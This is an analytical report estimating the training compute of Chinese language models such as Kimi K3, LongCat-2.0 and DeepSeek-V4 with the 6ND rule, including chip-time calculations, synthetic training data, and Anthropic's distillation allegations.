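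Tech Buzz China and Cunningham assumed that K3 was trained on 35 trillion tokens, as LongCat was, and estimated 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP for its pre-training. That is 10% more than the 2.2 × 10^25 that the rule gives, and they don't explain the difference. Their figure for LongCat matches the rule, which they note leaves out attention. Using 114 billion active parameters or 38.5 trillion tokens would have given 2.4 × 10^25, but they mention neither number. The 2.4 may be a misprint for 2.2, because they describe the result as slightly more than twice LongCat's 1.0 × 10^25, but they also call it about a quarter of 10^26, which fits 2.4 better. The 10% difference matters little because the token count could be wrong by a factor of two.

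### Borrowing a token count

Analysts who use another model's count need a set of models to choose from. Most of the Chinese developers covered here do publish one.

| Model | Released | Pre-training tokens | Active parameters | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 14.8 trillion | 37 billion | 400 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 trillion | 32 billion | 484 |
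| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | about 15 trillion on top of K2's | 32 billion | 953 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 32 trillion | 13 billion | 2,462 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 33 trillion | 49 billion | 673 |
| LongCat-2.0 | June 2026 | more than 35 trillion | 48 billion on average | 729 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | no confirmed figure | 104 billion | unknown |

Moonshot is the only developer in the table that gave token counts for earlier models and then apparently stopped. It was still giving them in January 2026, when it told the press that it had trained K2.5 from K2's base model on another 15 trillion tokens of text and other media (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The 6ND rule gives 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP for K2 and 2.9 × 10^24 for the continued training. Epoch AI's convention is to add the base model's compute, which brings K2.5's total to about 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

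Estimates of K3's training compute that borrow a token count from Moonshot's earlier models depend on which count they use. K2's 15.5 trillion tokens give 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, while the 30.5 trillion that K2.5 had processed by the end of its training give 1.9 × 10^25. The K2.5 count seems the better guide because it shows how much data Moonshot had used by early 2026, and it is close to the 32 to 35 trillion tokens that DeepSeek and Meituan reported for their 2026 models. If K3 was trained on a similar number of tokens, its pre-training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

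That figure is based on the assumption that Moonshot made the same choices as its competitors. The number of tokens a developer uses depends on how much good text it has, how often it repeats that text, how much of its training data was generated by other models, and how long it can reserve its chips. Moonshot may have had trouble finding enough data for a much larger model, or it may have made more passes over the data it had. Outsiders couldn't tell which from the weights.

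Token counts from different developers also aren't directly comparable, because some tokenizers, the software that splits text into tokens, produce fewer tokens from the same text. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a model from outside China, puts its pre-training at 12.5 trillion tokens and estimates that the same text would make more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers its developers tested. They based this on samples of English, Korean and mathematical text rather than the whole dataset. By that estimate, training a given model on the text would take at least 17% less compute with Motif's tokenizer than with the others. An analyst who assumes that K3 processed as much text as another model therefore still doesn't know K3's token count.

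Moonshot trained K3 on images as well as text, and the model processes both as tokens, so a count borrowed from a text-only model leaves out the image tokens. K3's separate image-processing module has only 401 million parameters and adds little to N, but the image tokens also pass through the main model.

The token count borrowed from Meituan's LongCat also affects estimates of China's chip needs. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham calculated that 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips could complete a run of K3's size in about 49 days, compared with about five days for 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Their range for the Huawei chips, 33 to 146 days, accounts for utilization and failures but not for the unknown token count. Using K2's 15.5 trillion tokens instead of LongCat's 35 trillion would reduce the 49 days to about 22.

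A token count for K3.1 Pro, a later Moonshot model, might help estimate K3's training compute, depending on what the count covers. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November 2026, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (2026). If Moonshot built the model by continuing K3's training, as it did with K2.5, a count for the new stage alone would leave K3's count unknown and omit K3's compute from K3.1 Pro's total. In that case, a cumulative count or a count for K3 itself would be needed.

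### Assuming a ratio of tokens to parameters

Another approach assumes that developers divide their compute sensibly between model size and data. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that, for a fixed amount of compute, an ordinary dense model performs best with about 20 training tokens per parameter. An analyst can multiply the number of parameters by this ratio to estimate the token count.

For K3, the result depends almost entirely on which ratio the analyst chooses.

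| Tokens per active parameter | Source of the ratio | Implied tokens for K3 | 6ND estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Chinchilla, for dense models | 2.1 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 400 | DeepSeek-V3 | 42 trillion | 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 484 | Kimi K2 | 50 trillion | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 673 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70 trillion | 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 2,462 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 256 trillion | 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP |

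The highest estimate is more than 100 times the lowest. The Chinchilla ratio must be wrong here, since it would mean that Moonshot trained K3 with less than half of K2's compute. Applying the ratio to total parameters gives 56 trillion tokens and 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which looks more reasonable, but the ratio is a rule for dense models, and there is no good reason to think that it holds for K3's total parameters.

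The ratio is too low for a mixture of experts because each expert processes only some of the tokens. In K3, an average expert processes one token in 56, or about 625 billion in a run of 35 trillion. The model can therefore keep learning from new data long after a dense model with 104 billion parameters would have stopped gaining much. How much longer depends on the fraction of experts that are active, which is smaller in K3 than in K2.

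Developers also have reasons not to aim for the ratio of tokens to active parameters that makes training cheapest. The active parameters determine the cost of every answer the model gives to users, so a company that expects heavy use can save money overall by training a smaller model on more tokens. In an extreme case, DeepSeek trained V4-Flash on almost as many tokens as V4-Pro, although V4-Flash has about a quarter of the active parameters. This suggests that DeepSeek prepared one dataset and used it for both models. If other developers work the same way, it is better to estimate K3's training compute from V4-Pro's token count than from its ratio. The token count gives 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for K3, and the ratio gives twice as much.

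### Reading compute off benchmark scores

The third method estimates training compute from the model's benchmark scores. An analyst plots scores against training compute for models with published figures, draws a trend line, and finds the compute at which the line reaches the new model's score.

K3's scores would put it near the top of such a chart. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), which also covers K3, describes two outside rankings of AI models at office work. K3 ranked above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in one and second only to Claude Fable 5 in the other. Moonshot AI places K3 behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the training compute of these models, so matching K3 to them doesn't give a compute figure for K3. The analyst has to fit the trend line to weaker models with known compute and extend it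 beyond the data.

Estimates of K3's compute from benchmark scores also depend on the benchmark. In Moonshot's results, K3 scored 42 on SWE Marathon, a programming benchmark, and Fable 5 scored 35, which would put K3's compute above Fable 5's. On HLE-Full, a set of difficult academic questions, K3 scored 43.5 and Fable 5 scored 53.3, which would put K3's compute well below Fable 5's. Extra post-training may explain part of such differences, as it apparently did when V4-Flash overtook the V4-Pro preview on several tests.

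A single benchmark score can be a poor guide to a model's training compute. In *Limite 1B*, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) describe a dense model with about 1 billion parameters, pre-trained on roughly 237 billion tokens, mostly mathematics. It scored 94% on the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students. They estimate its training compute at 1.71 × 10^21 FLOP, 10 to 1,000 times less than that of models with similar scores. An analyst who inferred its compute from those models would overestimate it by that much.

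Limite 1B is a specialized model. Prignano and colleagues warn that it can misread ordinary requests and that its mathematical ability is a poor guide to its performance elsewhere, so a broad set of tests would show that it is a small model. K3 did well on programming, office work, web research and image tests, a breadth Moonshot can't have reached by training on one subject. Averaging over many benchmarks would remove much of the error from specialization for K3, but not the error from developers getting better at training, because an improved method can raise scores on all the tests together.

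Moonshot AI says that K3's new architecture and better training and data recipes give "an approximate 2.5× improvement in overall scaling efficiency" over K2. This most naturally means that K3's recipe needs about 2.5 times less compute than K2's to reach the same capability. If so, a trend line drawn through models as efficient as K2 would overestimate K3's compute by a factor of about 2.5. For example, if K3 took 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the trend line would give 5.5 × 10^25.

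If K3 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, as K2 was, its pre-training would have taken 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and the claimed efficiency gain would make it perform like a model trained with K2's recipe and 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Without any efficiency gain, K3 would need about 39 trillion tokens to reach the same level. Benchmark scores can't distinguish between these two cases, and their token counts span almost the whole range suggested by borrowing counts from other models.

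Dividing a benchmark-based estimate by 2.5 would not reliably correct it, because the announcement and the abstract don't define scaling efficiency or describe the comparison behind the number. Moonshot may have measured how quickly the error falls in pre-training, which doesn't translate directly into benchmark scores, and it may have used models much smaller than K3. The 2.5 covers only the gain over K2, so an analyst whose trend line includes DeepSeek's or Meituan's models would also need to know how efficient those models' training recipes were.

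## LongCat-2.0: a run on Chinese chips with a varying number of active parameters

LongCat-2.0, whose token count analysts borrowed for K3, comes from Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery. Meituan released it on 30 June 2026 and said it had trained the model entirely on Chinese-made chips. The model card, *LongCat-2.0*, gives 1.6 trillion total parameters, about 48 billion active ones per token and more than 35 trillion pre-training tokens. Meituan's technical blog has more detail. Tabbit, which makes a web browser, summarizes the blog in *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026) but warns that it could not recheck the original.

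The 6ND rule uses a single value for the active parameters, but in LongCat-2.0 that number changes from token to token. The model also keeps 135 billion parameters in a table, whose entries it looks up instead of multiplying.

### Between 33 and 56 billion

In DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models, the router sends every token to the same number of experts. XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* explains that LongCat-2.0 also has "zero-computation experts", which return a token's numbers unchanged, and that the router decides for each token how many of them to choose. Punctuation and spaces need little processing, so they use few real experts. The number of active parameters ranges from 33 billion to 56 billion.

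Meituan used the same design in LongCat-Flash, a 560-billion-parameter model from 2025 with 18.6 to 31.3 billion active parameters. According to *LongCat Flash Chat*, the model's card, the training software held the average at a target of about 27 billion to keep the load on the chips steady. Whenever the average drifted, a controller adjusted a bias on the experts.

It is also the right N for estimating training compute, because each token takes 6 FLOP per active parameter and the total is the sum over all tokens. A billion tokens at 40 billion active parameters and a billion at 56 billion take as much compute as two billion tokens at 48 billion.

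If the lowest count belongs to tokens that use no real routed experts and the highest to tokens that use only real ones, the average shows how often the router picks a real expert. For LongCat-2.0 that is (48 − 33) ÷ (56 − 33), or 65% of the time. For LongCat-Flash it is 66%, so Meituan probably set a similar target for both.

Because the weights are public, outsiders could test the average by running the model on a large sample of text and counting the real experts it used. But the result would depend on the text, and nobody outside Meituan has the training data. Correcting the average would lower the compute estimate by at most 31%, if every token had used 33 billion parameters, or raise it by at most 17%, if every token had used 56 billion.

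### The embedding block

Besides the ordinary embedding table, LongCat-2.0 has an N-gram table, which stores lists of numbers for sequences of up to five tokens. This lets the model recognise a common phrase without working it out in its layers. The N-gram table holds 135 billion parameters, 8.4% of the total.

A 6ND estimate should leave this table out, just as it leaves out the ordinary embedding table. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a Meituan paper, presents such tables as a way to add parameters without a matching rise in computation. Meituan must have left the table out of its active count, because the table's 135 billion parameters are more than twice the maximum active count of 56 billion.

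The optimizer does some arithmetic during training to update the table's rows. Even at 20 operations per parameter per step, updating all 135 billion parameters for a million steps would take 2.7 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of the run's total. The table matters much more for memory. At two bytes per parameter it takes up 270 GB, more than four 64 GB chips can hold, and Meituan had to devise a separate method of splitting it across the cluster.

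Meituan had a reason to accept this trouble. According to XYZ Labs, the technical blog reports that adding another 135 billion expert parameters brought almost no improvement.

### The estimate

With 48 billion active parameters and 35 trillion tokens, the rule gives

6 × (48 × 10^9) × (35 × 10^12) = 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

Tech Buzz China and Cunningham get the same result. Here is how it changes with other choices of N.

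| Parameters counted | N | FLOP for 35 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest active count | 33 billion | 6.9 × 10^24 |
| Average active count | 48 billion | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Highest active count | 56 billion | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Average plus the N-gram table | 183 billion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| All parameters | 1.6 trillion | 3.4 × 10^26 |

Before rounding, the estimate is 1.008 × 10^25, less than 1% above the EU's threshold. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because Meituan's "more than 35 trillion" is a minimum and the rule omits multi-token prediction and the comparisons between tokens in attention. Meituan trained on hundreds of billions of tokens in million-token contexts, using a form of sparse attention that it developed from DeepSeek's. If attention on those tokens took as much compute as V4-Pro's layer settings imply for that length, 500 billion of them would add 1.6% to the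 estimate.

Post-training took additional compute, which Meituan's published figures don't include. i-SCOOP's *LongCat 2.0 by Meituan pushes trillion parameter models onto Chinese chips* describes three specialist groups, for tool use, reasoning and interaction, that Meituan distilled into one model, much as DeepSeek did for V4.

### From operations to days

Tech Buzz China and Cunningham went on to ask whether a Chinese cluster could have done this much arithmetic in a reasonable time. They used the formula

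accelerator-days = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilization × productive share × 86,400).

An accelerator is any chip built for AI work, including Nvidia's GPUs and the NPUs in Huawei's Ascend series. The productive share is the fraction of elapsed time in which training moves forward, excluding time lost to failures and restarts.

Meituan claims to have trained LongCat-2.0 on "a 50,000-chip domestic compute cluster", according to The Next Web's *China’s Meituan says its new AI model was trained on domestic chips*. Meituan did not name the chip, saying only that each had less memory than an H800, which has 80 GB, and that memory became the main bottleneck. Huawei's Ascend 910C has 128 GB and its 950 series at least 112 GB, so Tech Buzz China and Cunningham concluded that Meituan used the older Ascend 910B, with 64 GB, or a similar chip from another Chinese company.

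They don't state the peak speed they used. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the 910B as three times weaker than Nvidia's H100, which has a BF16 peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, so the 910B's peak would be about 330 trillion. At 30% utilization, a chip does 99 trillion useful FLOP per second, or 8.6 × 10^18 per day, so the run needs 1.18 million accelerator-days of uninterrupted work.

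Tech Buzz China and Cunningham considered productive shares between 40% and 75%. A share of 70% gives 1.7 million accelerator-days, or 34 days on 50,000 chips, close to their base case of 1.7 million and about 33 days. A faster chip with a lower productive share would give the same numbers.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Accelerator-days | Days on 50,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
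| None: 330 trillion FLOP/s, 30% utilization, 70% productive | 1.7 million | 34 |
| 75% productive | 1.6 million | 31 |
| 40% productive | 2.9 million | 59 |
| 50% utilization | 1.0 million | 20 |
| 18.9% utilization | 2.7 million | 53 |
| 40 trillion tokens | 1.9 million | 38 |
| 40,000 chips in use | 1.7 million | 42 |
| 910C chips, at 781 trillion FLOP/s | 0.7 million | 14 |
| N-gram table counted as active | 6.4 million | 128 |
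| All parameters counted | 56 million | 1,122 |

The last row can't be right, since Meituan would have had to begin the run in 2023. The other rows are physically possible. Most of the uncertainty comes from utilization and the productive share, which nobody outside Meituan has measured.

### The borrowed 30%

Tech Buzz China and Cunningham took the 30% from a Huawei model they call Pangu Ultra, but the figure matches a different Huawei model, Pangu Ultra MoE. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes a mixture of experts with 718 billion parameters that reached 30.0% utilization on about 6,000 Ascend chips, up from 18.9% on about 4,000 before Huawei's engineers tuned the system. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a dense model with 135 billion parameters that reached more than 50% on 8,192 chips.

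The 30% figure is the better choice for LongCat-2.0, which is also a mixture of experts. It may still be too high, because Huawei simulated around 10,000 configurations of Pangu Ultra MoE on the 910B and picked the fastest. Meituan also had to synchronize about eight times as many chips.

Huawei's report allows a more direct comparison because it also gives the training speed. The cluster processed 1.46 million tokens per second, or about 243 per chip. The layer sizes in the report imply about 39 billion active parameters, counted the same way as for V3. To finish 35 trillion tokens in 33 days, each of Meituan's 50,000 chips would have had to average 245 tokens per second, including time lost to failures. If the chips were productive 70% of the time, each would have needed to process 351 tokens per second while running, on a model with 23% more active parameters than Huawei's. That is about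 1.8 times as much arithmetic per second as Huawei achieved per chip.

If Meituan's chips had only matched Huawei's, the run would have taken 41 days without interruption and about 58 days at 70% productive time.

The two calculations probably disagree because they count different operations. By the 6ND rule, 243 tokens per second on 39 billion parameters is 57 trillion FLOP per second, or 17% of a 330-trillion peak. Huawei's 30% utilization figure most likely includes attention between tokens and multi-token prediction, which the rule omits, and a peak below 330 trillion would explain some of the rest. Dividing a 6ND count by a utilization figure that includes those operations will make the run look shorter than it was.

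Meituan may have achieved higher utilization than Huawei. It says its cluster layout raised pre-training throughput by about 30%, and XYZ Labs, drawing on a Chinese article, reports utilization above 30%. However, Tech Buzz China and Cunningham say Meituan did not disclose its utilization. A run of about 58 days also seems reasonable, so 33 days is better read as the fast end of the range.

### Which figures came from Meituan

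| Figure | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Total and active parameters | 1.6 trillion; 33 to 56 billion, about 48 billion on average | Meituan |
| Pre-training tokens | more than 35 trillion | Meituan |
| Number of chips | more than 50,000 | Meituan |
| Memory per chip | less than 80 GB | Meituan |
| Duration | "more than a month" | Meituan, as summarized by Tabbit |
| Type of chip | Ascend 910B class | Tech Buzz China and Cunningham |
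| Peak speed | about 330 trillion FLOP/s | calculated from Epoch AI's comparison |
| Utilization | 30% | Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, from Huawei |
| Productive share | 40% to 75% | Tech Buzz China and Cunningham |
| Total FLOP, accelerator-days, 33 days | | calculated by outsiders |

Meituan also gave a rough total for chip time, but accounts differ on the unit. An early version of the model card, posted before the weights, gives "millions of accelerator-hours", while i-SCOOP gives accelerator-days. Days must be closer, because 910B chips would need 8.5 million hours for the estimated FLOP even at peak speed, and 50,000 chips running for a month add up to 36 million hours. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham considered their 1.7 million accelerator-days consistent with Meituan's report, although "millions" fits the slower estimates better.

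The hardware calculation converts the 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP from the 6ND rule into a duration, so it isn't an independent estimate of the compute. If the token count were wrong by a third, the duration would change by a third and would probably still look reasonable.

A separate estimate has to start from the chips and the time. If 50,000 chips at 330 trillion FLOP per second ran for one to two months at 30% utilization, and 40% to 75% of that time was productive, they would have done between 0.5 and 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. This agrees with the 6ND estimate to within about a factor of two and rules out 3.4 × 10^26. It still relies on a utilization rate taken from elsewhere, and the chip count and duration come from the same company as the token count.

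Meituan's previous training run makes a run of this length believable. According to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), the company pre-trained LongCat-Flash on more than 20 trillion tokens within 30 days. By the 6ND rule, that run took 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of LongCat-2.0's total.

### Identifying the chips

A FLOP estimate is almost no help in identifying who made the chips. LongCat-2.0's pre-training needs an average of 75 trillion FLOP per second from each of 50,000 chips over 31 days. That is 23% of the 910B's peak, 10% of the 910C's and 8% of the H800's, all of which are possible. The same total would also take 10,000 H800s about 34 days at the utilization that the 6ND rule implied for DeepSeek-V3. The released weights therefore can't confirm Meituan's claim that it used no Nvidia chips.

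Other details give conflicting evidence about which Chinese chip Meituan used. Tabbit reports that readers inferred the Ascend 910C from Meituan's acknowledgment of HCCL, Huawei's software for communication between chips. The acknowledgment is good evidence for Huawei chips but doesn't distinguish the 910B from the 910C. XYZ Labs also mentions 64 GB of memory per die. A 910C has two dies with 64 GB each, so the memory limit that Tech Buzz China and Cunningham used to rule out the 910C doesn't exclude it if the developer treats each die as a separate accelerator.

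The cluster's layout is some evidence for the 910C. Meituan grouped its machines into superpods of up to 48, with fast links inside each one. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 of its 910C chips, in 48 machines of eight. The match could be a coincidence, but it weakens the memory figure's case for the 910B.

The choice makes little difference to the FLOP calculation if Meituan counted dies. Huawei's claimed speed for the CloudMatrix 384 works out to 781 trillion FLOP per second per chip, or about 390 trillion per die, which shortens the base case from 34 days to 28. If Meituan counted whole 910C chips, the base case falls to 14 days, which doesn't fit "more than a month" unless the cluster ran very inefficiently.

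### The chips behind DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek-V4 presents the same problem with less information, because DeepSeek published no hardware figures. When DeepSeek released the preview, it said it had optimized the model for Huawei's Ascend platform, and Huawei announced support on its Ascend 950 systems. Neither announcement identifies a stage of training. Reuters reported that DeepSeek used Huawei chips for some of the training, but not for which stage. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance* notes that the support Huawei documented for V4 from the first day was for inference, which means running the finished model.

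According to a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham found that that many Huawei chips could plausibly serve DeepSeek's users and do much of its post-training. Most of the time in reinforcement learning goes to generating answers, and Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's at this than at pre-training.

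The FLOP estimate doesn't rule out pre-training on Ascend chips either. With the same 30% utilization and 70% productive time as for LongCat-2.0, 16,000 Ascend 910C chips could do the 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP estimated for V4-Pro in about 43 days.

The better arguments against it concern number formats and dates. DeepSeek trains its models in FP8, which the 910C does not support natively. The 950 series does, but Tech Buzz China and Cunningham don't expect the 950DT, the version they use in their training estimates, until late 2026, months after V4 came out. The transcript, as they describe it, doesn't show when DeepSeek received its allocation. DeepSeek could have pre-trained V4 in another format on older chips, but there is no public sign that it did.

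Other companies' behaviour also makes Nvidia chips the likelier choice for V4's pre-training. In *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) examined vacancies at six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek. Their best guess was that these companies often use domestic chips for inference but rarely to pre-train large models. Meituan was not among the six, and its LongCat-2.0, released six days after the study was published, would be a large exception.

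## Kimi K2 and MiniMax: training data written by other models

The 6ND rule counts every training token the same way, whether a person or a model wrote it. For text written by a model, the rule includes the compute used to train on the text but not the compute used to generate it. If a developer generates the text with a model on its own chips, it uses that extra compute itself, and outsiders can roughly estimate the amount. If the text comes from another company's model, that company used the compute to generate the text and to train the model that wrote it. Moonshot has described how it generated data for Kimi K2. The American company Anthropic has accused MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek of training on text from its Claude models.

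### How Moonshot made data for K2

Good text is scarce, and a model trained on the same text many times starts to memorize it instead of learning from it. Moonshot therefore had a language model rewrite part of K2's pre-training data. *Kimi K2* describes the procedure for text that is rich in facts. Moonshot prompted the rewriting model to vary the style and point of view. The model rewrote long documents piece by piece, in sequence, so that the result would stay coherent. Moonshot's diagram shows a 4,096-token passage split into 256-token pieces. Moonshot then checked that each rewritten passage still meant the same as the original. It also turned mathematical documents into something like study notes and translated mathematics from other languages into English.

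Moonshot tested the method on an early version of K2, using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Training on the original text ten times gave 23.76% correct answers. Rewriting the text once and training on the new version ten times gave 27.39%, and training once on each of ten rewritten versions gave 28.94%.

The 6ND rule gives about the same training compute for all three runs, because each processed ten times the length of the original text. Rewriting adds to this, since a model uses 2N FLOP to read a token and another 2N to write one. If the rewriting model is as large as the one in training, a single rewrite adds 4N to the 60N that ten training passes need for each original token. On that assumption, one rewrite adds 7% more compute and gains 3.6 percentage points, while ten rewrites add 67% and gain 5.2 points. Most of the benefit came from the first rewrite, and in K2's actual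 training data Moonshot rewrote each body of text at most twice.

Moonshot made fine-tuning examples of a model using software tools. It collected more than 3,000 real tools and had models invent over 20,000 more. It created thousands of simulated assistants with different sets of tools and gave each of them tasks with written criteria for success. Other models played the users and, in many cases, the tools. The simulated tools were designed to fail sometimes. A model checked every attempt against the criteria, and Moonshot kept only the successful ones. For programming tasks, it also ran real code in isolated test environments.

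### The compute to write a trillion tokens

Suppose a developer uses a model with 37 billion active parameters, the size of DeepSeek-V3, to write one trillion tokens. The cost is

2 × (37 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 7.4 × 10^22 FLOP,

or about 2% of V3's pre-training compute. The share of GPU hours is larger, because chips run less efficiently when they write text. For writing, the table below uses the 5% to 20% utilization that Denain and Wu assumed for reinforcement learning. For reading prompts, it uses the 35% that V3 reached in pre-training, since a chip can process all of a prompt's tokens together.

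| Work | FLOP | Share of V3's pre-training FLOP | H800 hours | Share of V3's pre-training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write 1 trillion tokens | 7.4 × 10^22 | 2% | 104,000 to 416,000 | 4% to 16% |
| Also read 1 trillion prompt tokens | 1.5 × 10^23 | 4.5% | 163,000 to 475,000 | 6% to 18% |
| Also discard half of the output | 3.0 × 10^23 | 9% | 327,000 to 950,000 | 12% to 36% |

At DeepSeek's price of $2 per GPU hour, the last row would cost between $0.7 million and $1.9 million, compared with $5.3 million for V3's pre-training. That range may be too low for some kinds of data. At the rate DeepSeek made R1's fine-tuning data, a trillion tokens would take 1.25 million GPU hours, nearly half of V3's pre-training. That data consisted of long chains of reasoning with the wrong ones removed, so rewriting short passages should be faster.

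Processing the prompt can also take far more compute than the table assumes. If the rewriting model processed a whole 4,096-token passage again before writing each 256-token piece, it would process 16 input tokens for every token it wrote. The input alone would then take 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, more than a third of V3's pre-training. Developers commonly avoid most of this by storing the results of the first pass, but Moonshot doesn't describe that part of its system.

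Moonshot doesn't give the share of K2's 15.5 trillion tokens that a model wrote, or name the rewriting model. If the share was 10% and the rewriting model was K2's size, reading and rewriting took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 7% of K2's estimated pre-training compute of 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. A smaller model would have used proportionally less. If Moonshot reuses the rewritten text for later models, it isn't obvious how much of this compute to count toward K2.

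The tool-use examples add very little to K2's training compute. Moonshot's pipeline produced tens of thousands of them. If there were 50,000 examples of 20,000 tokens each, and the models processed 100 tokens for every token kept (to allow for failed attempts, simulated users and repeated reading of the conversation), the total would be 6.4 × 10^21 FLOP, about 0.2% of K2's pre-training.

### Anthropic's allegations

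On 23 February 2026, Anthropic said it had identified three campaigns to collect Claude's outputs for training other models. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the number of exchanges for each company and the abilities the requests focused on.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers against written criteria, alternatives to politically sensitive queries |
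| Moonshot | more than 3.4 million | reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million | coding by agents, tool use |

Anthropic attributed the campaigns to the companies with "high confidence", based partly on data attached to the requests. It said it found MiniMax's campaign while the company was still training the model, and that MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic competes with all three companies and supports export controls on chips. It hasn't published the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the totals.

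None of the three had responded publicly or to reporters when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* later that month. Anthropic has since made two more accusations. In June it told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had run nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely used industry technique and the accusations an attempt to hold back China's AI.

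In September, Anthropic alleged that Moonshot had trained Kimi on Claude's answers, citing a case of nearly 300,000 requests from Kimi's users. The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*, a Russian-language article based on Bloomberg's reporting, reports that China's commerce ministry had already rejected similar claims from US agencies as having no factual or legal basis.

Michael Kratsios, a technology official in the Trump administration, said in July that Moonshot had relied on Claude Fable to develop Kimi K3. Moonshot had not issued a statement when The News International published *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*. Researchers interviewed for Shen's (2026) *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* pointed to the lack of evidence. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3, also doubts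 the claim. He writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that Fable 5 probably came out too late to have had any effect on K3 as a teacher.

### From exchanges to tokens

Anthropic counted exchanges, so an estimate in FLOP needs an assumption about their length. Epoch AI used Lambert's figure of 10,000 tokens per exchange and rounded MiniMax's total down to 10 million exchanges, which gives 100 billion tokens. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert's first response to the allegations, used 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and got 150 to 400 billion tokens for MiniMax and Moonshot together. Nobody outside these companies has measured the length. If the 10,000 tokens include the prompts, which are long when an agent resends its whole conversation at every step, Claude wrote far fewer than 10,000 tokens per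 exchange.

On Epoch AI's figure, writing the data took little compute. A model of V3's size could write 100 billion tokens with 7.4 × 10^21 FLOP, in 10,000 to 42,000 H800 hours, for less than $100,000. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, but even a trillion active parameters would raise the total to only 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Training on the data also takes little compute. One pass over 100 billion tokens takes a model of V3's size 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of its pre-training compute. MiniMax could easily have written this much text with its own model, so the gain from using Claude would have been better text, whose quality depends on the compute Anthropic used for training and research.

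The number of tokens is therefore a crude measure of how much such data helps. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens at the lengths Interconnects uses, compared with 4.3 billion in R1's whole fine-tuning set. But Interconnects expected the exchanges to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model, and thought they were most likely the work of a small team running experiments. Some of the requests asked Claude to grade answers, and a grade takes only a few tokens but can determine how reinforcement learning changes a model. Anthropic also says that developers use a stronger model to generate tasks for reinforcement learning, in which case the weaker model never trains on the stronger model's answers.

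### How much compute a teacher can save

The best-documented example is the set of smaller Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's data. Epoch AI collected the scores below. MATH contains competition math problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. The last column gives the fine-tuning compute from the 6ND rule for two to three passes over R1's 4.3 billion tokens.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA | Fine-tuning compute |
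|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 1.7 to 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 0.7 to 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 4 to 5 × 10^20 FLOP |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 0.8 to 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP |

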